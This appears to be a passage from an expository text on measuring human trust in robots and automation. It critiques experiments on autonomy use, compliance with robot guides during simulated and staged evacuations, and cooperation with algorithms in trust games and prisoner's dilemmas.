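A pasteurisation plant is highly structured, but robots often work in places that change, so Desai and colleagues argued in 2012 that methods for measuring trust in traditional automation would need changes to suit robots. In their experiment, participants drove a real robot through a slalom course, with an autonomous mode and a shared mode that gave them more control. The robot became unreliable for a while near the start of some runs, and in the middle or near the end of others. The researchers kept the workload high so that participants would need the autonomy to finish in time and do a second task as well. The share of time in autonomy is therefore a poor measure of trust in this experiment, because even participants who distrusted the robot had a strong reason to leave the autonomy on.

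The drops in reliability changed when and how often people switched modes, and also affected their trust and their ratings of their own performance. Desai and colleagues also found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. People's opinions of the robot may therefore partly reflect how well they think they performed, which makes trust and self-confidence harder to separate.

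Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* to see whether a robot could detect a loss of trust from behaviour alone. After every wrong turn, an audio message had told participants how many wrong turns there had been and what the penalty was. If people switched autonomy off because of the robot's mistakes, many switches should have followed one of these messages, but few did.

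| When reliability dropped | Mode switches | Switches that followed a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| In the middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late in the run | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

Across the three conditions, 361 of the 400 switches (about 90%) came without a preceding warning. Participants may have made some of these switches because they saw a mistake coming, and others for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Counting all 361 as losses of trust would therefore be an assumption, since the warnings do not explain them.

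Kaniarasu and colleagues then analysed only the switches that a warning had prompted. They counted the warnings each participant had received since the last switch and measured how long the participant took to respond to the latest one. Participants who had accumulated more warnings took longer to respond (a correlation of 0.475). They also gave the robot lower trust ratings after the run (−0.40), but spent a larger share of the run in full autonomy (0.42).

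Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face a repeatedly failing system cannot tell its failures from their own, so they accept the easier way of controlling it. The cause could also run the other way, because participants who leave an unreliable robot in charge will experience more wrong turns and so hear more warnings, whatever their reason for leaving it in charge. The figures also do not prove that the people who trusted the robot least used autonomy most. Given those two correlations, the correlation between trust and time in autonomy could be anywhere from −1 to about +0.66.

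Participants switched modes most when reliability dropped in the middle of a run, and they took twice as long to leave autonomy then as after an early drop. Among switches that followed a warning, however, participants responded most slowly after early drops. Kaniarasu and colleagues infer that people take longer to recognise a problem when they have only just started using the robot. These results rest on fewer than 40 switches, so the conflict between them may not mean much. In both cases, participants left autonomy on for a time after it had become unreliable, and that delay adds to autonomy-on time whether or not the person still trusts the robot.

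### Measuring trust during the run

Inertia and timing also affect the trust ratings that researchers compare with behaviour. In 2013 Desai and colleagues therefore supplemented end-of-run ratings by measuring trust repeatedly while people drove. They then calculated the area under the curve of trust against time. Dividing this area by the length of the run gives the average level of trust.

Suppose an operator rates her trust from 0 to 10 every two minutes during two ten-minute runs. In one run the robot fails early and then recovers, and in the other it fails at the end.

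| Minute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 51 |
| Late failure | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 75 |

Each two-minute slice contributes 2 × the average of the ratings at either end, so the first slice of the early-failure run adds 2 × 5.5 = 11. Judging by the end-of-run ratings, she seems to have trusted the robot more in the run with the early failure (7 against 3). Judging by the areas, she seems to have trusted it less in that run, with an average of 5.1 against 7.5 in the other.

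Suppose she keeps the autonomy on whenever her trust is at least 5. If her trust changes at a steady rate between ratings, the autonomy is on for 52% of the run with the early failure and 92% of the run with the late one. A researcher who compared these shares with the end-of-run ratings would conclude that behaviour contradicted trust, even though trust completely determined her behaviour. Some weak or reversed correlations between autonomy-on time and trust could therefore come from a poor measure of trust. But the area under the curve is still a self-report, and frequent ratings give the operator another task.

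Yanco, who worked on the experiment, reports that early drops in reliability harmed trust during the run differently from middle or late drops, a difference the end-of-run questionnaire could mask. Twelve people drove the robot without feedback about its confidence in itself, and sixteen drove it with feedback. Everyone's pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and work on the secondary tasks.

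The feedback that increased mode switching without changing trust also helped people choose between autonomy and manual control, but raised their workload. A person who knows that the robot's confidence is low at one corner can take over there and hand control back afterwards without changing her general opinion of the robot.

The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust. Their average ages also differed, at 37 without feedback and 22 with it. A report on the research team's grant, hosted on Grantome, instead says that feedback on the robot's status "can improve trust" while adding to workload. The report covers the whole project, so this may rest on other experiments. It also says that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation, though being less aware would be an odd reason to let it run for longer.

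### Twenty-four robots and two operators

*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) analysed a simulated search in which pairs of operators supervised 24 robots. By default the robots searched a building for victims on their own, but an operator could take manual control of any one of them. Each pair did three 25-minute trials on the same map, with the 34 victims in different places each time.

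Operators spent more time driving robots by hand in later trials. In interviews, many said the path planner could not be trusted, because robots went back to places they had already searched and missed others. Gao and colleagues conclude that operators lost trust over the three trials and so took over more.

This is plausible, but the operators didn't rate their trust, so the conclusion is based only on what they said afterwards and the behaviour it is meant to explain. Practice could also explain the result. By the third trial the operators knew the building and had driven robots through it for up to 50 minutes, so they may have become more confident in their own driving. A rise in self-confidence could have the same effect on manual control as an equal fall in trust, if people weigh the two as the milk plant operators seemed to.

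Gao and colleagues grouped 137 trials by how often the operator took manual control. Operators found significantly fewer victims in trials with little manual control than in the others. Those who took over most often did no better than those who took over moderately often, and they reported more time pressure.

The researchers then built a simulation in which trust and performance affect each other. The simulated operator judges the automation by comparing how fast the team is finding victims with how fast she expected it to. Her trust moves gradually towards that judgement, and she takes over more often when her trust is lower. Taking over helps the team find victims until she is overloaded. A time constant, τ, represents inertia and determines how fast her trust moves. If trust follows a standard exponential delay, the fraction of the gap between trust and judgement that closes in 25 minutes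 is 1 − e^(−25/τ), with τ in minutes.

| How often operators took over | Initial trust | Time constant | Gap closed in 25 minutes | Variance in takeovers explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 95% | 90 minutes | 24% | 0.20 |
| Moderately | 60% | 60 minutes | 34% | 0.81 |
| Often | 15% | 30 minutes | 57% | 0.41 |

An operator in the moderate group who started the trial with 60% trust in the automation and judged that it deserved 30% would still have about 50% trust at the end. Because her trust would change so slowly, how long she left the robots alone would depend more on her initial trust than on what the robots did during the trial.

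The model reproduced the number of victims found to within 2.3% for each group. This match is weak evidence about trust, because Gao and colleagues chose the initial trust levels and time constants to make the simulation fit the behaviour. None of the operators who took over most reported the 15% given for their group. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other variables might explain the groups' behaviour equally well and that fitting one data set does not validate a model.

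### How closely autonomy-on time followed rated trust

Jieun Lee's data allow the most direct comparison, because every run has both a trust rating and the share of time spent in automatic mode. The correlation between the two was 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variance in automatic time. Trust was somewhat more closely related to how often operators adjusted the pump by hand, with a correlation of −0.48, or 23% of the variance.

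Both correlations were calculated as if the 324 runs were independent, but they came from nine people who did 36 runs each. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.31 would be about 0.21 to 0.41. With only nine independent observations, it would be −0.45 to 0.81. The correct interval is probably closer to the wider one, because most of these people hardly changed their behaviour from run to run.

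Three of the nine participants used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump. For automatic mode to average 63.9% of the time overall, the remaining three must have used it about 92% of the time. No one was near the average. For the six who never changed modes, trust could rise or fall over 36 runs without changing autonomy-on time. Lee writes that the three who used only the automatic pump trusted it significantly more than the three who used only manual control, but the p-values for the comparison are above 0.4, so the difference was not significant.

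Across the nine versions of the plant, average trust was lowest, at 72.8 out of 100, when the pump ran 10% too fast and its display was randomly wrong. It was highest, at 84.9, when the pump missed its target at random but the display was accurate. The automatic pump was on 62.9% of the time in the first case and 64.0% in the second, so a 12-point difference in trust came with a difference of about one percentage point in use.

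Muir and Moray's operators, by contrast, used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. Both results can be right if trust affects autonomy-on time mainly when it crosses the point at which a person would rather do the job herself. Researchers would then find a strong relationship when faults push many people across that point and almost none when most people stay on one side. In Lee's experiment, average trust stayed above 70 out of 100 on every version of the plant.

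For robots, there is less evidence that trust and the use of autonomy change together. In the slalom experiment, drops in reliability changed both trust and switching, but feedback changed only switching. Among participants who responded to warnings, those who had heard more warnings trusted the robot less but used its autonomy more. The search-robot experiment described earlier found no correlation between trust ratings and the share of time spent in autonomy.

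In a review of research on automation use, Parasuraman and Riley write that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that interactions between these factors and large individual differences make use hard to predict. Experiments support this. Autonomy-on time tends to fall when a machine's failures make people distrust it, but it may fall late, or not at all in people who were already set on one mode. Autonomy-on time is more informative about trust when a researcher follows the same person over many runs and also records their self-confidence. If two people leave a robot's autonomy on for different lengths of time, that alone is weak evidence about which of them trusts it more.

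## Whether people do what the robot says: compliance as a measure

Someone following a guide robot out of a burning building cannot switch it off or steer it, but can follow its directions or go another way. Researchers cannot measure autonomy-on time here, so they count how often people follow the robot, which is one form of the cooperation rate. The same approach works for alarms, software that gives advice and household robots that make requests. The result depends heavily on which occasions the researchers count.

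### Agreement, compliance and switching

The agreement rate is the share of a system's recommendations that match the person's final decision. The compliance rate is the share of the system's alarms on which the person acts. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the system in which the person changes her answer to match the system's.

Suppose a robot surveys 100 rooms and recommends searching or skipping each one. The operator decides from the camera feed before she sees the recommendation. Her decision matches the robot's on 80 rooms, and she switches to the robot's recommendation on 5 of the other 20. Her agreement rate is 85 / 100 = 85%, but her switch rate is 5 / 20 = 25%. If she had ignored the robot, her agreement rate would still have been 80%.

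If m is the share of first answers that already match and s is the switch rate, then

agreement rate = m + (1 − m) × s.

Suppose a trainee's first answers match the robot's on only 60 rooms, and she changes her mind on 25 of the other 40. Her agreement rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.625, which is also 85%. But she gave way to the robot in 62.5% of their disagreements, and the operator in 25%. A researcher who had only their final answers would conclude that the robot influenced them equally. (The formula assumes that nobody who agreed with the robot at first then moves away from it.)

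The switch rate comes closest to showing the robot's influence, but it is harder to measure. The researcher has to collect an answer before showing the recommendation, which slows the task, and a person who has committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. The rate is also based on fewer cases, because only disagreements count. With 20 disagreements, a switch rate of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 47%. A person may also switch because the disagreement made her look again and notice her own mistake, which shows more trust in her own eyes than in the robot.

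### Compliance in baggage screening

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, measured compliance in an airport security task. Thirty certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half the participants had a diagnostic aid, software that flags suspected weapons, which they could turn on or off at any time. The aid was 75% reliable. It flagged every bag that contained a weapon but sometimes marked the wrong object, and it also flagged some harmless bags.

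The two formulas are

compliance = TP_P / TP_DA

reliance = TA_P / TA_DA.

TP_DA is the number of bags in which the aid reported a target, and TP_P is how many of those the participant rejected. TA_DA is the number in which the aid reported no target, and TA_P is how many of those the participant passed. If the aid flags 40 bags and a screener rejects 30 of them, her compliance is 75%. If it clears the other 60 and she passes 57, her reliance is 95%. Her agreement rate is (30 + 57) / 100 = 87%. Reliance here means accepting an all-clear, which is one way of leaving a system uncorrected.

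The screeners followed the aid more than the students did, although the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance | 96% | 88% |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.95 |
| Estimated "compliance" of people without the aid | 59% | 39% |
| Estimated "reliance" of people without the aid | 94% | 89% |

The last two rows are estimates, based on the participants who worked without the aid, of how often people would have matched it by chance or skill. For each group, Chavaillaz and colleagues report d′, which measures how well people tell bags with weapons from harmless ones, and c, which measures how reluctant they are to reject a bag. Under the standard model, people reject a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of bags with weapons and Φ(−d′/2 − c) of harmless ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the unaided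 screeners, d′ was 2.29 and c was 0.43, so they rejected about 76% of bags with weapons and 6% of harmless ones. If three-quarters of the aid's alarms fell on bags with weapons, these screeners would have matched 0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 6%, or about 59%, of the alarms without seeing them.

The same calculation gives 39% for the students. The estimated gap between the groups without the aid (20 points) is therefore about as large as the real gap with it (18 points), which suggests the screeners complied more because they were better at spotting weapons. The aid raised compliance by roughly the same amount in both groups. The estimates are rough because they treat every member of a group as average.

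Chavaillaz and colleagues give a different explanation. They note that the screeners' compliance almost equaled the aid's reliability and suggest that experts were better at judging how reliable it was. They also suggest that experts used the aid to confirm their own decisions while novices used it as a guide. The correlations between trust and compliance fit this second idea well. Students who trusted the aid more complied more (a correlation of 0.56), but there was no sign of a relationship among the screeners (−0.06). Neither figure is precise, because there were only 15 students and 12 screeners.

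The analysis covers only the 12 screeners who used the aid. The researchers excluded three others who never turned its support on. These three may have trusted the aid least, but the average compliance of 76% does not include them. Similarly, the time to first switch-off is undefined for an operator who never turns the autonomy on.

### Choosing a guide in a simulated emergency

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, compared what people did with what they said about trust. They recruited participants online to find the exit of a virtual office building. Each person completed two rounds, in different buildings, and decided before each whether to have a robot as a guide. The robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or went to a corner with no exit and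 stopped. It behaved the same way in both rounds.

The experiment had two versions. In the first, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus by getting out within 30 seconds, and the bonus shrank to nothing by 90 seconds. In the second, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out and "survive", with the word "EMERGENCY" on the screen and an instruction to act as they would in a real emergency. The robot in this version had waving arms and signs identifying it as an evacuation robot. In the first round, 84.9% of people chose the robot in the bonus version and 69.8% in the emergency version. Many in the emergency version explained that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

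After each round, participants could agree or disagree that they had trusted the robot when they made their decision, or answer "Trust was not involved in my decision". The second-round results cover the 90 people in each version who had followed the robot in the first round, 30 for each kind of behaviour.

| Second round | Followed, reported trust | Followed, did not report trust | Did not follow, reported trust | Neither | φ |
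|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 44 | 23 | 4 | 19 | 0.422 |
| Emergency | 48 | 11 | 1 | 30 | 0.745 |

(The published counts for the emergency version differ by one person in places. The table uses those that reproduce the published φ.)

The phi coefficient, φ, is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 if everyone who follows the robot reports trust and nobody else does, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Calling the four counts in a row a, b, c and d,

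φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For the emergency, the phi coefficient between reporting trust in the robot and following it is (48 × 30 − 11 × 1) / √(59 × 31 × 49 × 41) = 0.745. The one person who reported trust but did not follow the robot explained that they had trusted it not to find the exit.

When money was at stake, many people kept using a robot they no longer trusted. After bad guidance, only 40% reported trust in the second round, compared with 80% after good guidance. But 70% used the robot again, compared with 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the emergency version, bad guidance reduced both trust and use. Only 35% reported trust, compared with 90% after good guidance, and half used the robot again, compared with 97%. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made no significant difference.

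*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), an earlier report of the same experiments by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, says that 26% of people in the bonus version and 12% in the emergency version followed a robot in the second round without reporting trust. In the bonus version, 20 people followed a bad robot without reporting trust, and 12 of them explained in their comments that they were curious. Only about half of the participants ranked money as their main motive, and the rest divided almost evenly between saving time and having fun. Counting everyone who followed the robot in the bonus version as trusting it would have been wrong for about a quarter of the group.

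The correlation of 0.745 probably overstates how well following the robot measures trust. Participants rated their trust after the round, when they already knew how it had ended, and they may have adjusted the rating to fit what they had done. The survey also asked them to respond to the statement "My decision to use the robot shows that I trusted the robot", which encourages answers consistent with that decision. The figure also combines results from good and bad robots, although the correlation among the 60 people who had seen bad guidance was still about 0.7.

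The experiment recorded a choice that people made before the robot moved, so it measured whether they wanted guidance, not whether they obeyed it. One participant chose the robot and then explored alone for fun. Pilot studies did use the robot's movement. In one version, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Robinette and colleagues dropped that version because people took so long to realise that the robot had failed. Timing how long those people followed would have measured how hard the failure was to notice.

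### Real smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged an emergency in a real building. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), the researchers did not tell the volunteers what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. In some cases the robot first led the volunteer into the wrong room and circled twice. With several other volunteers it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm.

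All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot in the emergency, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In the virtual emergency, half of the people who had seen bad guidance refused to use the robot again. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot perform badly, so the true rate of following it after bad guidance could be as low as about 75%.

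When everybody follows the robot, the compliance rate can't measure differences in trust. The volunteers who had seen the robot fail may have trusted it much less than the others, or just as much, and the rate would be 100% either way. The phi coefficient is undefined because one of the four totals in its denominator is zero. To learn how trust affected behaviour, the researchers would have needed a situation in which some people refused.

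Follow-up studies made the robot fail in other ways. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Paul Robinette told R&D World that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it for more instructions and 3 left through the marked emergency exit. If the 42 include the 26 from the main experiment, 11 of the other 16 followed the robot. The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that they could dissuade participants from following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency.

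This may help to explain the difference between the two experiments. In the virtual building, the robot had already failed at the emergency task it was about to repeat. In the real building, it had failed to show somebody to a meeting room, and a volunteer could reasonably suppose that an emergency guide was better at emergencies. The virtual experiment also asked people whether they wanted the robot and told them that those with a bad guide typically did not survive. Volunteers in the real building had to work out for themselves, with an alarm sounding, that they could ignore the robot.

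*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) found the same willingness. A robot offered to lead people to a distant exit they knew less well, and 95.28% followed. The study had 112 subjects, but that percentage fits 101 out of 106, so it probably leaves a few of them out.

The distance of the exit matters because the number of people who follow a robot includes those who would have gone that way without it. If 10% of people would choose the distant exit with no robot present and 95% do so with one, the formula for the agreement rate gives a switch rate of (0.95 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 94%. If 80% would have chosen that exit anyway, the switch rate is (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 75%. Most people would probably not choose an unfamiliar exit without the robot, so following it in this study is better evidence of its influence than following it to the front door would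 be.

### Odd requests from a faulty robot

People can obey a robot even without danger or time pressure. In Salem, Lakatos and colleagues' *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), participants met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made several unusual requests. People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but their decisions about whether to do what it asked did not seem to differ substantially from those of the other group. The nature of the request did make a significant difference, for example whether its effects could be undone, as they can after moving a vase but not after pouring away a bottle of wine.

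Compliance may still measure trust despite this result. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, behaviour changes only when trust crosses the level of perceived risk. If the faults reduced a person's trust from 8 to 5 out of 10, only a request with a risk between 5 and 8 would change whether that person complies. The model also predicts the effect of the type of request, because an irrevocable request carries more risk. If trust governs these choices, the faults should affect compliance with some requests and not others, and an average over all requests could hide this.

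The result could also mean that, unless the harm seemed permanent, people did what the robot asked for reasons unrelated to how much they trusted it.

### Explanations of obedience

The title of the 2016 paper attributes the volunteers' behaviour to overtrust, meaning that they trusted the robot more than its performance warranted. The dark room is the best evidence for this, since people had to ignore both their own view of the room and a safe route they had just walked. But following the robot does not establish what people believed about it. Participants in the virtual bonus experiment behaved much like the volunteers in the building, with 70% using a bad robot again, yet nearly half of that 70% did not report trusting it.

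The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Robinette worked. People can obey authority without believing that it is right, as when a driver follows a police officer's directions into what looks like a dead end. The robot's label may have given it authority, and so may its having directed the volunteers since they arrived. But a label is not enough, because the virtual robot had one too and half of the people who had seen it fail did not use it. Both experiments also involved time pressure. Salem and colleagues' participants obeyed a household robot, so if authority was the cause there, it did not come from an emergency.

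People may also have followed the robot because they were in an experiment. The 2016 researchers suggested several such reasons, according to the Christian Science Monitor: the volunteers may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow it to complete the study. If they knew they were safe, they saw almost no risk, and following the robot would show very little trust, as it would in an empty car park. A volunteer might also have trusted the university not to endanger her and given no thought to the robot. One participant in the virtual experiment wrote about trusting the programmers and not the robot, but was still counted as having reported trust.

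None of the experiments can rule out this explanation, because all the participants knew they were taking part in research. The smoke made the danger more believable than a message on a screen, but the volunteers had come for a study about robots, and a robot told them where to go. Salem and colleagues' participants may have found odd requests unsurprising in a laboratory. Politeness is least likely to explain the results of the virtual experiment, because people could choose to go alone and many did, but that experiment is also the most open to the objection that nobody was in danger. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that people sitting safely at home are unlikely to feel what they would in a real emergency, and say it is difficult to determine which of the two settings produces more realistic behaviour.

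People may also follow a bad guide because they have nothing better. In the virtual building nobody knew the way, and the instructions said that about half of the people without a robot survived. Several participants who followed a robot after it had guided them badly wrote that it did better than they would alone. They were judging their own chances, much like the pasteurisation operators who left the pump in automatic mode because they doubted their own skill. A lack of alternatives cannot easily explain what happened in the real building, where the volunteers had a marked emergency exit and could go back the way they had come. Smoke and an alarm may have stopped some of them from noticing or remembering these routes, but following the robot for that reason is also different from trusting it.

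A researcher could separate some of these explanations by changing who gives the directions. If people followed a cardboard arrow, or a human guide who had just got lost, as readily as they followed the robot, the reason could not be overtrust specific to robots. A group with no guide would show where people go by themselves, and so how many of the robot's followers had changed their route. To find out whether trust matters, the researcher would also need directions that some people refuse. For example, the robot could point to exits that look less and less safe, and the researcher could record the exit at which each person stops following.

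## Cooperation in games and shared tasks

A person following a guide robot depends on it, but nothing she does leaves the robot better or worse off. Economists use games with money at stake to study situations in which each side can help or harm the other, and researchers now have people play these games with machines. The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma both produce a cooperation rate, but the two rates relate to trust differently.

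### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave pairs of strangers $10 each. The first player could send any part of her $10 to the second. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the second player could then return as much as he liked. If she sent everything, he held $40 and she had nothing unless he returned some.

If she sends x dollars and he returns a share r of the tripled money, she ends with

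10 − x + 3rx.

The first player finishes with more than the $10 she started with only if the second player returns more than one-third of what he receives. For example, if she sends $6, he receives $18. She breaks even if he returns $6 and finishes with $13 if he returns $9. A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, so a first player who sends money to make a gain must expect him to care about something else too.

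People can send money for reasons other than trust, and the experimenters designed the game to exclude several of them. The strangers played only once, so nobody could build a reputation. They could not sign a contract or threaten to punish each other, and their decisions were anonymous. Even so, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and the average was $5.16, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). A researcher could report the cooperation rate as 94%, the share of first players who sent money, or as 52%, the share of the available money they sent.

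People may send money in the trust game out of generosity as well as because they expect a return. Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that first players lost money on average in the 1995 experiment and in many later ones, so sending money was a bad investment if a return was their only motive. To separate the two motives, researchers compare the trust game with a dictator game, in which the second player cannot send anything back. If people send $5 on average in the trust game and $2 in the dictator game, about $3 of the $5 comes from expecting a return, and they would have sent the other $2 anyway.

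### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what one player earns with a traditional set of payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

Both players earn more if both cooperate (3 each) than if both defect (1 each). But each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

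Suppose a player believes that her partner will cooperate with probability p. She expects to earn 3p points if she cooperates and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p if she defects, so defecting earns her 1 + p more on average. That advantage rises from 1 point, when she is sure her partner will defect, to 2 points, when she is sure her partner will cooperate. In a single round, a selfish player therefore expects to gain more by defecting the more she trusts her partner. If she cooperates, she must have some other reason, such as thinking it unfair to exploit someone who cooperates.

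In a repeated game, players may also cooperate because they fear retaliation. If a player's partner cooperates until she defects and then defects for good, over ten rounds she earns 10 × 3 = 30 points by always cooperating and 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 by always defecting. A selfish player would therefore cooperate even if she believed her partner would exploit her as soon as it was safe. If both players know which round is last, she can earn 32 by defecting only then, because her partner cannot punish her afterwards.

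People cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a fixed partner also has time to earn a player's trust.

Concerns about fairness can lower cooperation rates as well as raise them. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either a generous partner or an extortionate one, which used a strategy that gave it an excessive share of the gains from cooperating. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate partner, although this reduced their own earnings. They may have known exactly what to expect from it, so their low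 cooperation rate could reflect resentment rather than doubt about what it would do.

Habit is harder to isolate. People may cooperate because they usually do so with strangers, or because they did so in the last round, just as some of the milk plant operators stayed in whichever mode they were already using. People with any of these motives may also trust their partner. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* compared a computer model's predictions with people's choices in 16 versions of repeated games, and found that the model needed a trust mechanism to explain those choices, even when the partner was not human. But trust in such a model is a variable that helps to predict the next move, and it may not match the attitude that a questionnaire would record.

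### Machines that hide or reveal what they are

Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich, who had earlier measured how long people can neglect a robot, later worked on machines that could cooperate with people when their goals partly conflicted. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in repeated games and chose the best, S++, to play against people. In games of at least 50 rounds, people and S++ cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with other people did not cooperate consistently either.

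Crandall and colleagues counted only rounds in which both players cooperated, so their rate describes the pair and may not show how often the person cooperated. If both players cooperate in 30% of rounds, the person could have cooperated in anywhere from 30% to 100% of all rounds.

The researchers then added messaging to the algorithm and called the new version S#. It has a set of ready-made strategies and estimates the most that each could earn. It discards any that fall short of a target, follows one of the others for several rounds, and then moves the target towards what it earned. It also sends messages describing its current strategy and considers its partner's proposals when choosing its next strategy. Players chose their messages from a fixed list at the start of each round and did not have to keep their word.

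In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or the algorithm S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. The payoffs were the same with and without messages, so the messages must have changed what people expected or wanted to do. They may have increased trust, but S# also sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, and a player who gives in to a threat can cooperate without trust. S# usually did what it said it would, while a sizeable share of the people broke some of their promises.

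Many participants could not tell S# from a person. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when people are told whether their partner is a bot. They recruited nearly 700 volunteers online, according to Scientific American, and paired each with a human or a bot for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told half of the volunteers the truth about their partner and told the other half that a bot was human or that a human was a bot.

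If a bot plays the same way whether it is labelled human or bot, any difference in how people first treat it must come from what they believe it is. *Human-Machine Interactions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that bots won more cooperation when they passed as human, and that people cooperated less once they knew the truth. The drop could mean that people expected a bot to defect, or that they expected it to cooperate and felt free to take advantage of it. Only the first is a loss of trust, but the cooperation rate falls in both cases.

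### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to ask players what they expect. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, did so in a series of experiments in the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from the American study. Everyone played once, for small sums of real money, and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI chose at random, with the same probability of cooperating as people in the same role had shown when playing one another.

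Their trust game gives each player two options. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who can cooperate by choosing 70 points each or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Handing over the decision gives the first player a higher expected score if they think the second player's chance of cooperating is above 30/70, or 43%. The table shows how many people cooperated, and how many in the prisoner's dilemma expected their partner to cooperate.

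| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player cooperated | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player cooperated | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, expected partner to cooperate | 59% | 51% | 48% | 45% |

American first players took the risk of cooperating with an AI about as often as with a person, which is good evidence that they trusted it to cooperate. American second players cooperated with an AI less than half as often as with a person. But the second player chooses between 70 points and 100 after the first has already cooperated, so nothing is uncertain and the second player cannot be harmed. Under Lee and See's definition, trust has no part in that choice, so the second player's rate measures willingness to repay trust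 instead.

A researcher who combined the two roles in equal numbers would find that Americans cooperated with the AI 56% of the time and with people about 75% of the time. She might conclude that they trusted the AI less, but the whole difference came from the second players, who were not deciding whether to trust it. An AI playing first against these Americans would have had good reason not to trust them, because it would earn an average of 0.34 × 70 = 24 points by handing over the decision, compared with 30 for ending the game.

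In the prisoner's dilemma, each choice mixes expectation with willingness. Among Americans who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. Together with the rates in the table, these figures imply that about 17% of those who expected defection cooperated anyway, with either kind of partner. If Americans had expected the AI to cooperate as rarely as they did, but had been as willing to return its cooperation as a person's, their cooperation rate would have been

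0.51 × 0.71 + 0.49 × 0.17 = 45%.

The rate with people was 49%, so lower expectations explain about 4 points of the 13-point gap. The other 9 points come from people who expected the AI to cooperate but were less willing to cooperate themselves.

That division is only approximate. The fall in expectations was not statistically significant. The fall in cooperation was significant on the planned one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, but would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. The trust game gives much stronger evidence. Of American second players who had expected their partner to cooperate, 80% cooperated with a person and 35% with an AI.

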